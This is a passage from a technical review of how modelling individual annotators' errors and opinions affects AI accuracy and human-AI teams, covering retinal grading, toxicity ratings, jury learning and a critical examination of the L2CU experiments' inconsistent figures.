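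On CIFAR-10H, the participants' error rates averaged 5.1% with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, well above the 1.7 or so that chance alone would produce. With individual matrices and ResNet-164, the teams' error rates had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to the 1.3 that chance would produce. So whether the human member was careful or careless made little difference to the team's accuracy. A pooled matrix gives a careless worker's labels the same weight as everyone else's, so it might protect the team less well, but testing this would require comparing the two kinds of matrix person by person.

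Learning which classes a person confuses takes far more labels than learning how careless they are. A typical CIFAR-10H worker made about ten mistakes in 200 images, and there are 90 ways to mistake one of ten classes for another. As in the worked example, twenty images of a class give only a rough error rate. If a worker calls 10% of cats "dog", estimating that rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes 100 cats, or 1,000 images if all the classes are equally common. Labelling 1,000 images would take about 75 minutes at the workers' average speed. That may be worthwhile for someone who will use a system every day, but hardly for an occasional user. The developer also needs the right answers for those images. One version of Kerrigan and colleagues' method works without the right answers, but it needs more labels from people.

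A small sample can also make people look more distinctive than they are. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), individual observers' confusions seemed to spread less widely over the classes than the whole group's. When the researchers cut the group's data to the number of trials one observer had completed, nearly all the difference disappeared.

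Even perfect knowledge of a person's errors could not have helped much on CIFAR-10H. A team that always chooses one of its two members' answers is wrong whenever both members are. ResNet-164 and the composite person were both wrong on 1.0% of images, and the pooled team was wrong on 2.6% in the same test, so it could have gained at most 1.6 points. On the noisiest ImageNet-16H images, VGG-19 and the person were both wrong on 13.0% and the pooled team was wrong on 19.9%, so it could have gained at most 6.9 points.

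Simulated people can't fill the gap if they all make the same errors. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024), for instance, simulated an expert using a single confusion matrix estimated from many real people's ImageNet-16H labels. A system working with this expert would have no individual errors to learn, because the expert would be the same as the average person.

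## Retinal photographs and toxic comments: modelling each annotator

In the object-recognition experiments, 25 labels per person were too few to show whether knowing an individual's errors helps a team. Some datasets contain thousands of labels from the same person, and researchers have used them to model annotators individually, both on tasks with a correct answer, such as grading photographs of the retina, and on tasks that may not have one, such as judging whether an online comment is toxic. Models that modelled each annotator separately often did better than models trained on pooled labels. But all of these experiments tested a model working alone, so they show what information pooling discards but not how a teammate could use it.

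### A separate output for each doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Doctors check for it by grading photographs of the back of the eye on a five-point scale from no disease to the most severe. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network on 126,522 photographs graded by 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees. Most of these doctors graded only a small fraction of the photographs, and two doctors who graded the same photograph agreed only 55.4% of the time.

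The baseline network had a single output and learned the average of the doctors' grades. If two doctors called a photograph mild and one called it moderate, the target was two-thirds mild and one-third moderate. Like the proportions in CIFAR-10H, this target shows how much the doctors disagreed but not who gave which grade.

Guan and colleagues then replaced the single output with 31. Each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 photographs got an output that learned to predict that doctor's grades, and the last output covered all the other doctors. The outputs shared the rest of the network, so even photographs that a doctor had never graded helped improve the features used to predict that doctor's grades. For a new photograph, the model averages the 31 predictions.

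Doctors differ in skill, so a further version of the model learned a weight for each doctor's output. If three of the 31 doctors with their own outputs graded a photograph, the procedure combines the predictions of the other 28 outputs and adjusts their weights to bring the result closer to the average of the three doctors' grades. An output gains weight if it helps predict other doctors' grades, especially those that the remaining outputs get wrong. The procedure needs no correct answers, so it could also give more weight to outputs that repeat an error most of the doctors share.

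Measuring accuracy required a better standard than the training grades. Three retina specialists graded 3,547 other photographs and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. These are still consensus labels, but the specialists produced them through discussion rather than by counting separate answers in a majority vote. Guan and colleagues removed these specialists' grades from the training data so that no network could do well by learning their habits. The results are averages over ten training runs.

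| What the network learned from | Error, five grades | Error, refer or not | Healthy cases cleared when 97% of referable cases are caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 23.83% | 9.92% | 79.60% |
| Consensus adjusted for each doctor's reliability | 23.74% | 10.12% | 79.97% |
| Separate outputs, equal weights | 21.86% | 9.75% | 81.81% |
| Separate outputs, learned weights | 20.58% | 9.07% | 82.69% |

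("Healthy" here means free of disease serious enough for a referral.)

The full method removed about one in seven of the baseline's errors on the five-point scale. Adjusting the consensus for reliability, with a method descended from Dawid and Skene's, barely helped, and still gave the network only one label per photograph. Using a separate output for each doctor reduced the error rate by 2 percentage points, even with equal weights. Guan and colleagues think this is because the network has to learn more from every photograph to predict what each doctor would say. For the decision that matters most in a clinic, whether to refer the patient, most of the improvement came from the weights. Letting the weights vary from photograph to photograph did not improve the results further.

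None of this work tested a human-AI team. The individual grades made the AI more accurate when working alone, and the final model gives every doctor the same answer. Each of its 31 outputs predicts how a particular doctor would grade a photograph, so in principle the system could warn a doctor whose predicted grade differs from the weighted average. But Guan and colleagues did not try this, and the model would have no output for a doctor who joined the clinic later.

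### Noise, bias and legitimate disagreement

People's labels can differ for several reasons. Noise makes the same person answer differently on different occasions. Bias, in the sense used here, is an error that a person makes consistently. Legitimate disagreement is also consistent, but no independent fact makes either person wrong. Asking people the same question twice reveals noise, but it can't distinguish bias from legitimate disagreement, because in both cases people repeat their answers. Telling those two apart requires a ground truth, or a good argument that none exists.

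Doctors who graded the same retinal photograph twice agreed with themselves 70.7% of the time. If doctors differed from one another only through noise, they would also agree with one another about 70.7% of the time, but they did so only 55.4% of the time. So noise could account for about 29 of the 45 points of disagreement between doctors, and stable differences for the other 15 or so. This split is rough, partly because a doctor who remembers the earlier grade will look more consistent than they are.

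As in the worked example, noise damages training much less than a shared bias does. Guan and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and replaced half of the labels with random wrong ones. Its error rate rose only from 1.0% to 2.3%, and was 8.2% even with 80% of the labels wrong.

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) argues that disagreement comes from the data and the context as well as from the annotators, even in tasks that seem objective. A blurred photograph, or a comment shown without the conversation around it, can divide people who would otherwise agree.

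### Is disagreement about toxicity just carelessness?

Online workers get tired, misread comments and click the wrong button. If such errors explain most of their disagreement, a majority vote is a sensible remedy, and a model of each individual would mostly learn that person's mistakes. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used repeated questions to find out how much of the disagreement these errors explain.

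Their main dataset came from Jigsaw, a Google unit that had collected ratings of 1.8 million online comments. Between four and ten people had rated each comment as toxic or not, and the dataset included 100,696 ratings from people who saw the same comment again. Gordon and colleagues define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they could rate the same comment many times, attentively and without remembering their earlier answers. Let f be the probability that a given answer departs from the primary label. On a yes-or-no question, two answers from one person differ when exactly one of them departs from it, so people contradict themselves at the rate

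r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Few people had rated the same comment more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled repeat ratings across comments with similar vote splits. Where 55% to 60% of raters had called a comment toxic, people contradicted their own earlier rating 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.18.

The next step removes the expected noise from the vote. If a share s of raters called the comment toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

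(s − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment that six out of ten raters called toxic, this gives 65%, because noise had made the raters look more evenly divided than they were. When the dissenting share is smaller than f, the method treats all of it as noise and returns a unanimous label.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a classifier with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic item above a random non-toxic one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against individual primary labels.

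Even a classifier that always gave the majority's label would have a ROC AUC of only 0.734, and it would miss about half of the cases in which a person consistently considers a comment toxic. Gordon and colleagues call 0.734 the best score any classifier could achieve. That would be true of accuracy, but ROC AUC measures ranking, so a classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object to them would score higher.

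Random carelessness explains only a small part of the drop. Without correction for noise, the majority classifier scored 0.697, so removing the noise recovered 0.037 of the 0.303 points it had lost. By contrast, when people chose which meaning of a word a sentence used, a task with a clear answer, the majority's answer matched 99.7% of the estimated primary labels.

The size of the correction is uncertain, though. For datasets without repeated questions, Gordon and colleagues use a method that predicts each person's ratings from patterns in everyone's ratings and counts wrong predictions as noise. On the Jigsaw data, the majority classifier scored 0.806 with this method instead of 0.734, perhaps partly because the method counts views that nobody else shares as errors. They also checked the main method on 2,662 cases in which someone had rated a comment at least three times, which showed the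 person's usual answer. The correction closed 36% of the gap between the measured ROC AUC and the score based on those usual answers.

A stable answer to repeated questions also may not be a considered opinion. Someone who clicks "not toxic" on every comment without reading it never contradicts themselves, and someone who has misunderstood the instructions may not either. Repeated questions can still rule out random slips as the main cause of disagreement.

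### An output for each rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, applied an approach much like Guan's to text. They used BERT, an early language model, to represent each post and added a small output layer, or head, for each annotator. One of their datasets had 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. Each post had about three labels, and the average annotator had labelled about 4,800 posts.

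Davani and colleagues also explain why majority labels can be hard to learn from. Suppose two groups of annotators each label a different post containing the same insult. If most of the first group find the insult hateful and most of the second group do not, the majority labels contradict each other, although every annotator may have been consistent.

The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags. A model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 at predicting the majority label. The model with 18 heads on shared layers took a vote among its heads and scored 59.5. Eighteen separate models scored 53.5, probably because some annotators had supplied too few labels to train a good model. The separate models also took seven times as long to train as the model with 18 heads.

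The heads scored 63.2 at predicting each annotator's own labels. This score cannot be compared directly with 57.3 because the target is different, and Davani and colleagues do not report how well the majority-label model predicts individuals' labels. Their experiment therefore shows that the heads help to recover the majority's view, but not how much they improve predictions for individual annotators.

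Variance among the heads was also a useful measure of the model's uncertainty. It tracked the real annotators' disagreement more closely than standard uncertainty measures did. It averaged 0.170 when the model got the majority label wrong and 0.049 when it got it right, out of a maximum of 0.25. A moderation system could pass high-variance posts to a person, which would be a simple form of learning to defer.

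Separate heads need plenty of data. On Reddit posts that 82 annotators had labelled for six emotions, the heads outperformed the majority-label model on only two. Some annotators had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and some had never marked any post as expressing a particular emotion. When Davani and colleagues kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

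Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, found the same weakness in many more languages. They compared a separate model for each annotator with a separate model for each cluster of annotators who tend to agree, and the cluster models did better in 11 of 15 datasets. Their comparison with majority voting is less convincing. The models trained on majority labels scored 23.5 for sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and 26.5 in Mozambican Portuguese, almost exactly what a model would score by always giving the most common label. These models had probably failed to learn the task, so outperforming them means little. All the scores also measure agreement with the majority, so they don't show whether the cluster models predict individual opinions any better.

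### Choosing whose judgement to predict

If some groups find a comment much more offensive than others do, a majority vote favours whichever group supplied the most annotators. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that this silences minority views in tasks where no universal truth exists. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), whose team overlaps with the one behind the disagreement deconvolution, argue in *Jury Learning* that developers should choose openly whose views count. A developer might ask for a jury of six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, predicts how each would rate the comment and averages their ratings. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median result.

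The model behind the predictions borrows from recommender systems, which use a person's past ratings and those of similar viewers to estimate how that person would rate a film. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). The ratings came from 17,280 people, most of whom had rated only 20 comments. The model combines the comment's text with the rater's identity and seven characteristics, including gender, race and political affiliation.

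On new comments, a standard pooled model's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A model that used the raters' characteristics but not their identities was off by 0.81, and the full model, which used both, was off by 0.61. This is also evidence against the carelessness objection, because random clicks are unpredictable and a rater's identity can improve predictions only if that person rates consistently.

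Here 20 ratings were useful, while 25 labels per person brought no improvement in object recognition, probably because there is something simpler to learn about toxicity raters. They may differ largely in how strict they are, which a model can represent with one number per person instead of a whole confusion matrix. Gordon and colleagues mention earlier work in which a simple personal adjustment of this kind made predictions for individuals far more accurate. This simplicity might also help explain why *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* found no significant benefit from having more labels per person.

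The pooled model was less accurate for some groups of raters than for others. Its average error was 0.87 for White raters and 1.12 for Black raters, compared with 0.60 and 0.65 for the full model.

Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse those designed by 16 of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators. Using the juries instead of the pooled classifier changed 13.6% of decisions, and the changes tended to be on comments that raters disagreed about more.

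This 13.6% measures change, and it can't be a gain in accuracy because there is no correct answer to compare against. It also combines the effect of the moderators' choices with the effect of switching from the pooled classifier to the jury model. The two models would sometimes disagree even if the jury matched the original annotators exactly. To isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, Gordon and colleagues would have needed to compare the moderators' juries with a representative jury in the same model.

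### Identity or demographics?

Jury learning gained a little from knowing raters' characteristics and much more from knowing who they were. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also holds for large language models, which researchers often ask to answer as a person of a certain age, gender and background would. They combined five datasets of texts rated for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with 147,297 ratings in total. They then trained Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to predict individual ratings. Some versions received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographic details (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number, or both. With the ID number, the model can learn during training how a particular rater tends to answer.

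For people whose other ratings were in the training data, demographics improved the predictions slightly and the ID improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID made no substantial difference. Four of the five datasets had only about 29 to 35 training ratings per person, so a modest number of examples was again enough to be useful.

For new people, adding IDs or demographics to the text gave a negligible improvement at most. An unfamiliar ID can't help. The result for demographics is more informative, because a model that had learned how, say, older women with degrees tend to rate politeness could have applied this to someone new.

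Demographics helped with familiar people mostly because the model used them to recognise individuals. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman in her late thirties with a graduate degree, this description identifies her as well as an ID number would. Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters who had a unique combination of characteristics with raters who shared a common one. The gains were largest for the first group, and the second showed no consistent or substantial gain. Recognising individuals may also explain some of the improvement that Gordon and colleagues found from group characteristics, since seven characteristics can single out many people.

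Orlikowski and colleagues tested only four characteristics, and all of their raters were in the United States. They discuss an earlier study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions and IDs made them worse, the reverse of their own result. Groups can differ on average even when membership is little help in predicting any one member's views. The pooled toxicity model's larger errors for Black raters are a reason to check whose views a system represents, but they don't justify guessing a person's views from their race.

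A questionnaire about age and education will therefore probably do little to help a system adapt to a new user. A few dozen of the user's own judgements are likely to be more informative.

### When a person's own judgement is the right target

Guan and colleagues predicted each doctor's grade only as a means to an end, because a doctor can be wrong about a retina. But when someone wants software to hide comments that they personally find abusive, their own reaction is the ground truth, and a model that follows the majority is wrong whenever they disagree with the majority. Of the four uses of individual judgements described earlier, this is the one in which imitation can be the right goal. The model should still imitate the person's stable opinion, so when its prediction differs from one of their labels, the prediction may be right and the label a slip.

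Whether a task has one right answer for everyone can depend on how the question is worded. Each person has their own answer to "Would you want to see this comment?" But "Does this comment break the forum's rule against threats?" may have a single right answer, and a moderator who has misunderstood the rule is making an error that a good assistant should catch. If a dataset records both kinds of judgement as "toxic", a developer can't tell legitimate disagreement from bias.

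Predicting everyone's opinion also doesn't settle what to do when one decision applies to everyone, as when a platform must remove a comment or leave it up. Jury learning makes the choice of whose opinions count explicit, but developers can still choose badly. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who selects racist jurors will get a racist model.

A human-AI team also cannot be more accurate than both of its members when the human's opinion defines accuracy. A model that perfectly predicts a moderator's judgements gives the moderator no new information. Its value is the labour it saves, because it can apply those judgements to a million comments that the moderator has no time to read.

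Whether diabetes has damaged a patient's retina is a question of fact, but the choice between treatments can depend on how the patient weighs their effects on quality of life. Gordon and colleagues suggest that a doctor could consult a jury that reflects the patient's preferences.

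## Image labelling with annotator profiles: the L2CU experiments

Pitawela and colleagues released L2CU (Learning to Complement Unseen Users) in January 2026. The models of individual doctors and raters in the last section were used without a human partner, but L2CU uses the same kind of information in a human-AI team. It sorts annotators into a few profiles by the mistakes they make, trains a model for each profile, and gives a new user the model for the profile they most resemble.

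In the published results, using annotator profiles raises the team's accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points over a single model for everyone. But the test labels came from simulated users, and several of the figures contradict one another. For the CIFAR photographs, the consistent figures suggest that profiles modelled on real annotators add about one percentage point.

### From labels to profiles

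L2CU first uses Crowdlab to compute a consensus label for each training image. It then groups each annotator's labels by the consensus label of the image and picks 20 at random from each group. For ten classes, this gives a list of 200 labels, which Pitawela and colleagues call a label vector. L2CU excludes annotators who have labelled fewer than 20 images in at least one class, which removed 588 of the 747 annotators in one of the datasets.

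A clustering method called fuzzy k-means groups similar vectors. It gives each annotator a degree of membership in every group, and L2CU assigns them to the group where their membership is highest. Each group is a profile. To choose the number of profiles, K, L2CU compares silhouette scores. An annotator's silhouette score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is their average distance from the other annotators in their own group, and b is their average distance from those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the groups are compact and far apart. A score near 0 means that annotators are about as close to the neighbouring group as to their own.

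L2CU next estimates a transition matrix for each profile. This is a confusion matrix for the whole group, with the consensus label used in place of the true label.

Each annotator has seen only a small part of the training set, so L2CU generates more labels. For every image, it samples up to five new labels from the row of the profile's matrix that matches the consensus label. For annotators like A in the worked example, a photo of a plane might get "bird" three times and "plane" twice. On CIFAR-10N, adding one generated label per image raised the team's accuracy from 61.5% to 98.0%, and adding five raised it to 98.9%.

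### The consensus label is still the target

Each profile's model has three parts. An image classifier scores the classes from the image alone, a small network turns the person's label into a second set of scores, and another small network combines the two. Write m for the probabilities that the whole model gives to the possible true classes, c for the consensus label, h for the person's label and T for the profile's transition matrix. Training minimises

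loss = CE(c, m) + λ × CE(h, Tᵀm)

where CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label in question. The first term rewards the model for recovering the consensus label. In the second, Tᵀm turns the model's beliefs about the true class into a forecast of what a person with this profile would say, and the term rewards beliefs that make the person's actual label unsurprising. The best weight λ was 0.1. Setting it to zero lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10N only from 98.9% to 98.2% with the best classifier, although it cost 3 to 4 points with two others.

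L2CU's main target is therefore still the consensus label. The model takes the individual's label as an input and learns to interpret it, whereas an imitation model would have that label as its target. Like a pooled model, L2CU depends on a good consensus. On the CIFAR-10N training images, a majority vote is right 91% of the time, while Crowdlab reached 98% in experiments by another team.

The invented labels limit what the model can learn about people, because the only property of an image that affects them is its class. The best answer the model can learn from the first term is therefore the one Bayes' rule gives when the profile's matrix replaces A's in the worked example. A developer could use the profile's matrix directly in the combination rule of Kerrigan and colleagues, without the two small networks. Pitawela and colleagues don't report a comparison with this method, so it is unclear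 what the networks add.

The same reasoning explains why the team is sometimes right when both members are wrong. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph of a plane 55% for bird and 45% for plane, and A also says "bird". A says "bird" for 60% of planes but only 40% of birds. Multiplying these rates by the classifier's probabilities gives 0.22 for bird and 0.27 for plane, so the team correctly answers "plane".

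### Matching a new user to a profile

A new user labels a short test with known answers, 20 images from each class. The CIFAR-10 test has 200 images, which the workers recruited by Peterson and colleagues took 15 minutes on average to label. A support vector machine, a classifier that works well with few examples, compares the user's labels with those of the training annotators and assigns the user a profile. Blending the profiles' models, weighted by how well each fits the user, did slightly worse than picking one.

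Before using the model, L2CU applies what Pitawela and colleagues call an entry condition, which excludes any user who was more accurate on the short test than the image classifier. This excluded 549 of the 2,571 CIFAR-10H workers. The whole group was right about 94.9% of the time and those admitted 94.0%, so the excluded workers must have averaged about 98%.

Pitawela and colleagues justify this condition by citing Steyvers and colleagues, who they say showed that a system can improve on a person only if the model outperforms that person. The theory is less strict, and the object-recognition results showed that a classifier somewhat worse than a person can still help if their errors are different enough. The condition is still a sensible precaution for L2CU, which lowered one pathologist's accuracy from 99.6% to 99.3%.

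The entry condition also makes one of the main results less impressive. Every admitted user in every experiment became more accurate with L2CU, but none of them had beaten the classifier on the short test. A system that ignored their labels and gave the classifier's answer would therefore also have improved on the accuracy of nearly all of them, without any complementarity.

### Results with and without profiles

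In the first experiment, fifteen simulated test users label CIFAR-10 photographs with the error patterns of the worked example, five users for each pattern.

The other experiments start from real people's labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) created CIFAR-10N by paying online workers to label CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, with three workers to each photograph. About 18% of the individual labels were wrong. Pitawela and colleagues used half of the eligible CIFAR-10N annotators to build profiles and the other half as new users. In another experiment, they kept the models trained on CIFAR-10N and treated the CIFAR-10H workers as the new users. Fashion-MNIST-H contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and Chaoyang contains microscope images of colon tissue that three pathologists labelled.

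| Dataset | Users alone | One model for everyone | Profile models | Number of profiles | Users not helped by the single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated | 88.0% | 83.5% | 96.8% | 3 | 10 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10N | 83.6% | 91.8% | 98.9% | 2 | 11 of 80 |
| CIFAR-10H | 94.0% | 91.1% | 99.3% | 2 | 73 of 2,022 |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 66.2% | 85.4% | 87.8% | 2 | 16 of 182 |
| Chaoyang | 85.8% | 91.5% | 98.8% | 3 | 1 of 2 |

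Pitawela and colleagues also tried other numbers of profiles on CIFAR-10N. Two profiles scored 98.9%, three 98.8%, six 98.6% and ten 97.2%. They think ten was too many because each profile then had few training users. With 79 users in total, ten profiles would have had about eight each.

In another test, they deliberately gave each user the model for a wrong profile. Accuracy fell to 82% in the simulation, 92% on CIFAR-10N, 90% on CIFAR-10H, 84% on Fashion-MNIST-H and 89% on Chaoyang. These scores are close to the single model's, and most are slightly lower. If the figures are right, a poor match removes the whole benefit of profiles.

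### How much the person adds to the AI

The main results compare the team with the user but not with the AI alone. Pitawela and colleagues also report how often each combination of right and wrong answers from the user, the AI and the team occurred. Adding up the combinations in which the AI was right gives its accuracy on its own.

| Dataset | Person | AI alone | Team | Person and team in the main results |
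|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 94.6% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 83.6% and 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10H | 94.0% | 97.1% | 99.3% | 94.0% and 99.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 88.8% | 77.1% | 95.9% | 66.2% and 87.8% |
| Chaoyang | 95.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% | 85.8% and 98.8% |

Only the CIFAR-10H row agrees with the main results. There the team outperforms the AI by 2.1 points, which is clear complementarity, at least with simulated labels. On CIFAR-10N, the AI scores 99.1%, slightly above or below the team depending on which of the team's two published scores is right.

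For the other datasets, the gaps between the two sets of figures are too large to be rounding errors. Every simulated user of a dataset labelled the whole test set, so the averages should match. The Fashion-MNIST-H row is the oddest. It shows people outperforming the AI by nearly 12 points, although the entry condition should have excluded such people.

Even the CIFAR-10H gain is uncertain. That experiment reused the CIFAR-10N models and seems to have used the same test photographs, so the AI should have scored about the same in both. It scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10H and 99.1% on CIFAR-10N. The difference could arise if one profile's classifier is much worse than the other's and the two groups of users are split very differently between the profiles. But if the AI's true score was 99.1%, the person added only 0.2 points.

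The simulated experiment includes no accuracy figure for the AI alone. In related work from the University of Surrey, classifiers of similar size trained on CIFAR-10N's error-prone labels reached 97.4% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, higher than the 96.8% of L2CU's profile-aware team.

### Problems with the single-model baseline

The case for profiles depends on the comparison with a single model, and the single model's score on CIFAR-10H can't be right. The average accuracy of its users reportedly fell from 94.0% to 91.1%, although only 73 of the 2,022 users failed to improve. For the average to fall that far, those 73 users would have had to lose an average of at least 80 percentage points.

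A second check leads to the same conclusion. Pitawela and colleagues report two rates for how the model changes users' labels. The positive alteration rate, A₊, is the share of a user's wrong labels that the model corrects, and the negative alteration rate, A₋, is the share of their right labels that it makes wrong. For the single model on CIFAR-10H, A₋ is 0.006, so even if the model had corrected nothing, accuracy could have fallen by no more than 0.6 points, to 93.4%.

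The two rates also give an estimate of what the score should have been. If a user is right with probability p, the accuracy after the model's changes is

p(1 − A₋) + (1 − p)A₊

This calculation is exact for one user and approximate for averages over different users. For the profile models on CIFAR-10N, it gives 0.836 × 0.996 + 0.164 × 0.954 = 0.989, which matches the reported 98.9%. Pitawela and colleagues give both rates for other CIFAR-10N results with more than one profile, and the calculation is within about one percentage point of all but one of these. For the single model, it gives 97.7%, but the reported figure is 91.8%.

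On this estimate, profiles raised accuracy on CIFAR-10N from 97.7% to 98.9%, a gain of 1.2 points instead of 7. On CIFAR-10H they raised it from 98.7% to 99.3%, a gain of about half a point instead of 8. Gains of this size would be plausible for people who make broadly similar errors.

The formula doesn't always shrink the gain. For Fashion-MNIST-H, it gives 87.0% with profiles and 75.7% without, a difference of 11 points instead of the reported 2. In the simulation, where all users are equally accurate and the formula should be nearly exact, it gives 91.5% and 74.8% instead of 96.8% and 83.5%. Profiles improve the results in every case, but the size of the improvement is unknown until the researchers correct the figures.

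Even if the single model's low scores are accurate, pooling is unlikely to explain them. In the worked example, a team using the average matrix never did worse than its stronger member as long as the AI's confidence was calibrated. L2CU's single model supposedly scored 91.8% on CIFAR-10N, where the classifier inside the profile models scores about 99% by itself. If the single model's classifier was as good, ignoring the user would have raised the score by about 7 points. Poor calibration and unsuccessful training are more likely causes, and a developer could fix either without knowing anything about individual users.

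### What the simulated users leave out

No live person took part in these experiments, and the user labels that L2CU received for the test images were all simulated. For each test user, Pitawela and colleagues estimated a transition matrix from that user's real labels, then drew new labels from it for every image in the test set. They acknowledge that the simulated labels for Fashion-MNIST-H and Chaoyang may not fully mimic real ones and describe the two CIFAR experiments as more realistic, but they generated the CIFAR test labels in the same way.

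As a result, a simulated user is equally likely to mislabel a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one. Real annotators' errors depend on the photograph as well as the class. Wei and colleagues showed this with visual comparisons and statistical tests, which set the errors in CIFAR-10N against errors that depend only on the class. They also found consistent differences in how well training methods coped with the two kinds of error.

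This matters for a team because the smear is likely to make the AI err too. In the CIFAR-10H experiment, the simulated users and the AI were both wrong on 0.22% of images, compared with the 0.17% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.01, whereas Kerrigan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 with real labels and ResNet-164.

If the correlation had been 0.14 here, both partners would have been wrong on about 0.7% of images. A team that always chose one of their two answers could then have scored at most 99.3%, which is L2CU's reported score, and only by choosing the right answer whenever either partner gave it.

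Simulation can also repeat a worker's one-off mistake many times. If a CIFAR-10H worker labelled one of their 20 cats "dog", the simulated version of that worker gives the same wrong label to 5% of cats, or about 49 of the roughly 980 in the test set. Pitawela and colleagues used the same 200 labels to match the worker to a profile. Chance variation in those labels therefore affects both the choice of profile and the errors in the test, which makes the match look better than it would with fresh labels.

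On Chaoyang, the problem is instead that the simulated pathologists make mistakes on images the real ones agreed about. The test images come from the dataset's original test set, which contains only images that all three pathologists labelled identically. The simulated pathologists are also copies of the three whose labels trained the system, so the experiment includes no unseen users.

### Whether the profiles are real

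The best silhouette score was 0.01 on CIFAR-10N and 0.09 on Fashion-MNIST-H. Pitawela and colleagues suggest that large groups of annotators have many subtle error patterns, which make profiles harder to distinguish. The score on Chaoyang was 0.99, but with three annotators and three profiles, each profile presumably contains only one pathologist, which necessarily makes it compact.

A low score doesn't prove there are no profiles, because the label vectors are a noisy way to compare people. L2CU picks the 20 labels for each class at random, so the seventh label for "plane" refers to a different photograph for each annotator. Two simulated users with identical habits would disagree on about 19 of the 40 labels for the two classes they confuse. Even the simulation, whose three profiles share no errors, scored only 0.34.

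The distance measure may be a problem too. The vectors appear from the description to contain class numbers, which for CIFAR-10 run alphabetically from airplane (0) to truck (9). If so, labelling a truck "automobile" moves an annotator eight units and labelling an airplane "bird" moves them two, although neither mistake is worse. Comparing the annotators' confusion matrices would avoid both problems.

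A simpler reason to expect weak profiles is that people tend to find the same things confusing. Wei and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10N workers mostly confused trucks with cars and animals with other animals. As a group, they were also more inclined to answer "automobile" than "truck" and "horse" than "deer". A pooled matrix already contains these shared tendencies. Two profiles might then separate little more than careful workers from careless ones, but Pitawela and colleagues show the recovered matrices only for the simulation, where they closely match the patterns built into it.

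In the wrong-profile test on CIFAR-10N, accuracy reportedly fell by 7 points when users were given the wrong profile. The swap should hardly matter if the two profiles are nearly identical, so either they differ more than the silhouette score suggests, or this result has the same fault as the single model's result.

In another experiment, Pitawela and colleagues varied how often the simulated users swapped their two classes. The results raise doubts about whether L2CU makes full use of a profile.

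| Share of labels swapped | Users alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 60% | 88% | 96.8% |
| 80% | 84% | 87.9% |
| 90% | 82% | 86.8% |

If the model had learned the users' habits, the team's accuracy should have been equal in the first two rows and risen after that. A user who calls 40% of planes "bird" and 40% of birds "plane" is exactly as informative as one who swaps 60%. One who swaps 90% is more informative than either, because reversing their labels makes them right nine times out of ten. But accuracy fell steadily. The higher swap rates may also have damaged the consensus labels. If they did not, the model was correcting users mainly by using the image and had not learned to reverse their labels.

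A comparison with a personal matrix would also have been useful. L2CU's short test collects 200 labels from each user, eight times as many as Kerrigan and colleagues had for their individual matrices. With that many labels, a personal matrix might do as well as a profile, and it wouldn't require the user to resemble anyone else.

### Earlier systems tested with real labels

L2CU grew out of two systems from a University of Surrey group that includes Gustavo Carneiro, one of L2CU's authors. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presented LECOMH. For each image, one network chooses whether to use the AI's answer alone or add labels from one, two or three people, and another network combines the answers. Training penalises the system for every label it requests, so it learns to request labels only when they are likely to help. *Learning to Complement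 and to Defer to Multiple Users* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) presented LECODU, which adds the option of using only the people's labels. LECODU was more accurate than LECOMH mainly when it could request few labels.

Pitawela and colleagues describe LECOMH and LECODU as complementing the same users who appear in training. That is true of the three Chaoyang pathologists, but in the CIFAR-10 experiments both systems learned from CIFAR-10N's workers and were then paired with CIFAR-10H's, who were different people. This was possible because both systems treat labellers as interchangeable. They pick labellers at random, and LECODU also shuffles the labels so that it can't favour anyone. The LECOMH researchers call this their system's main limitation, since it implicitly assumes that all labellers perform about equally well.

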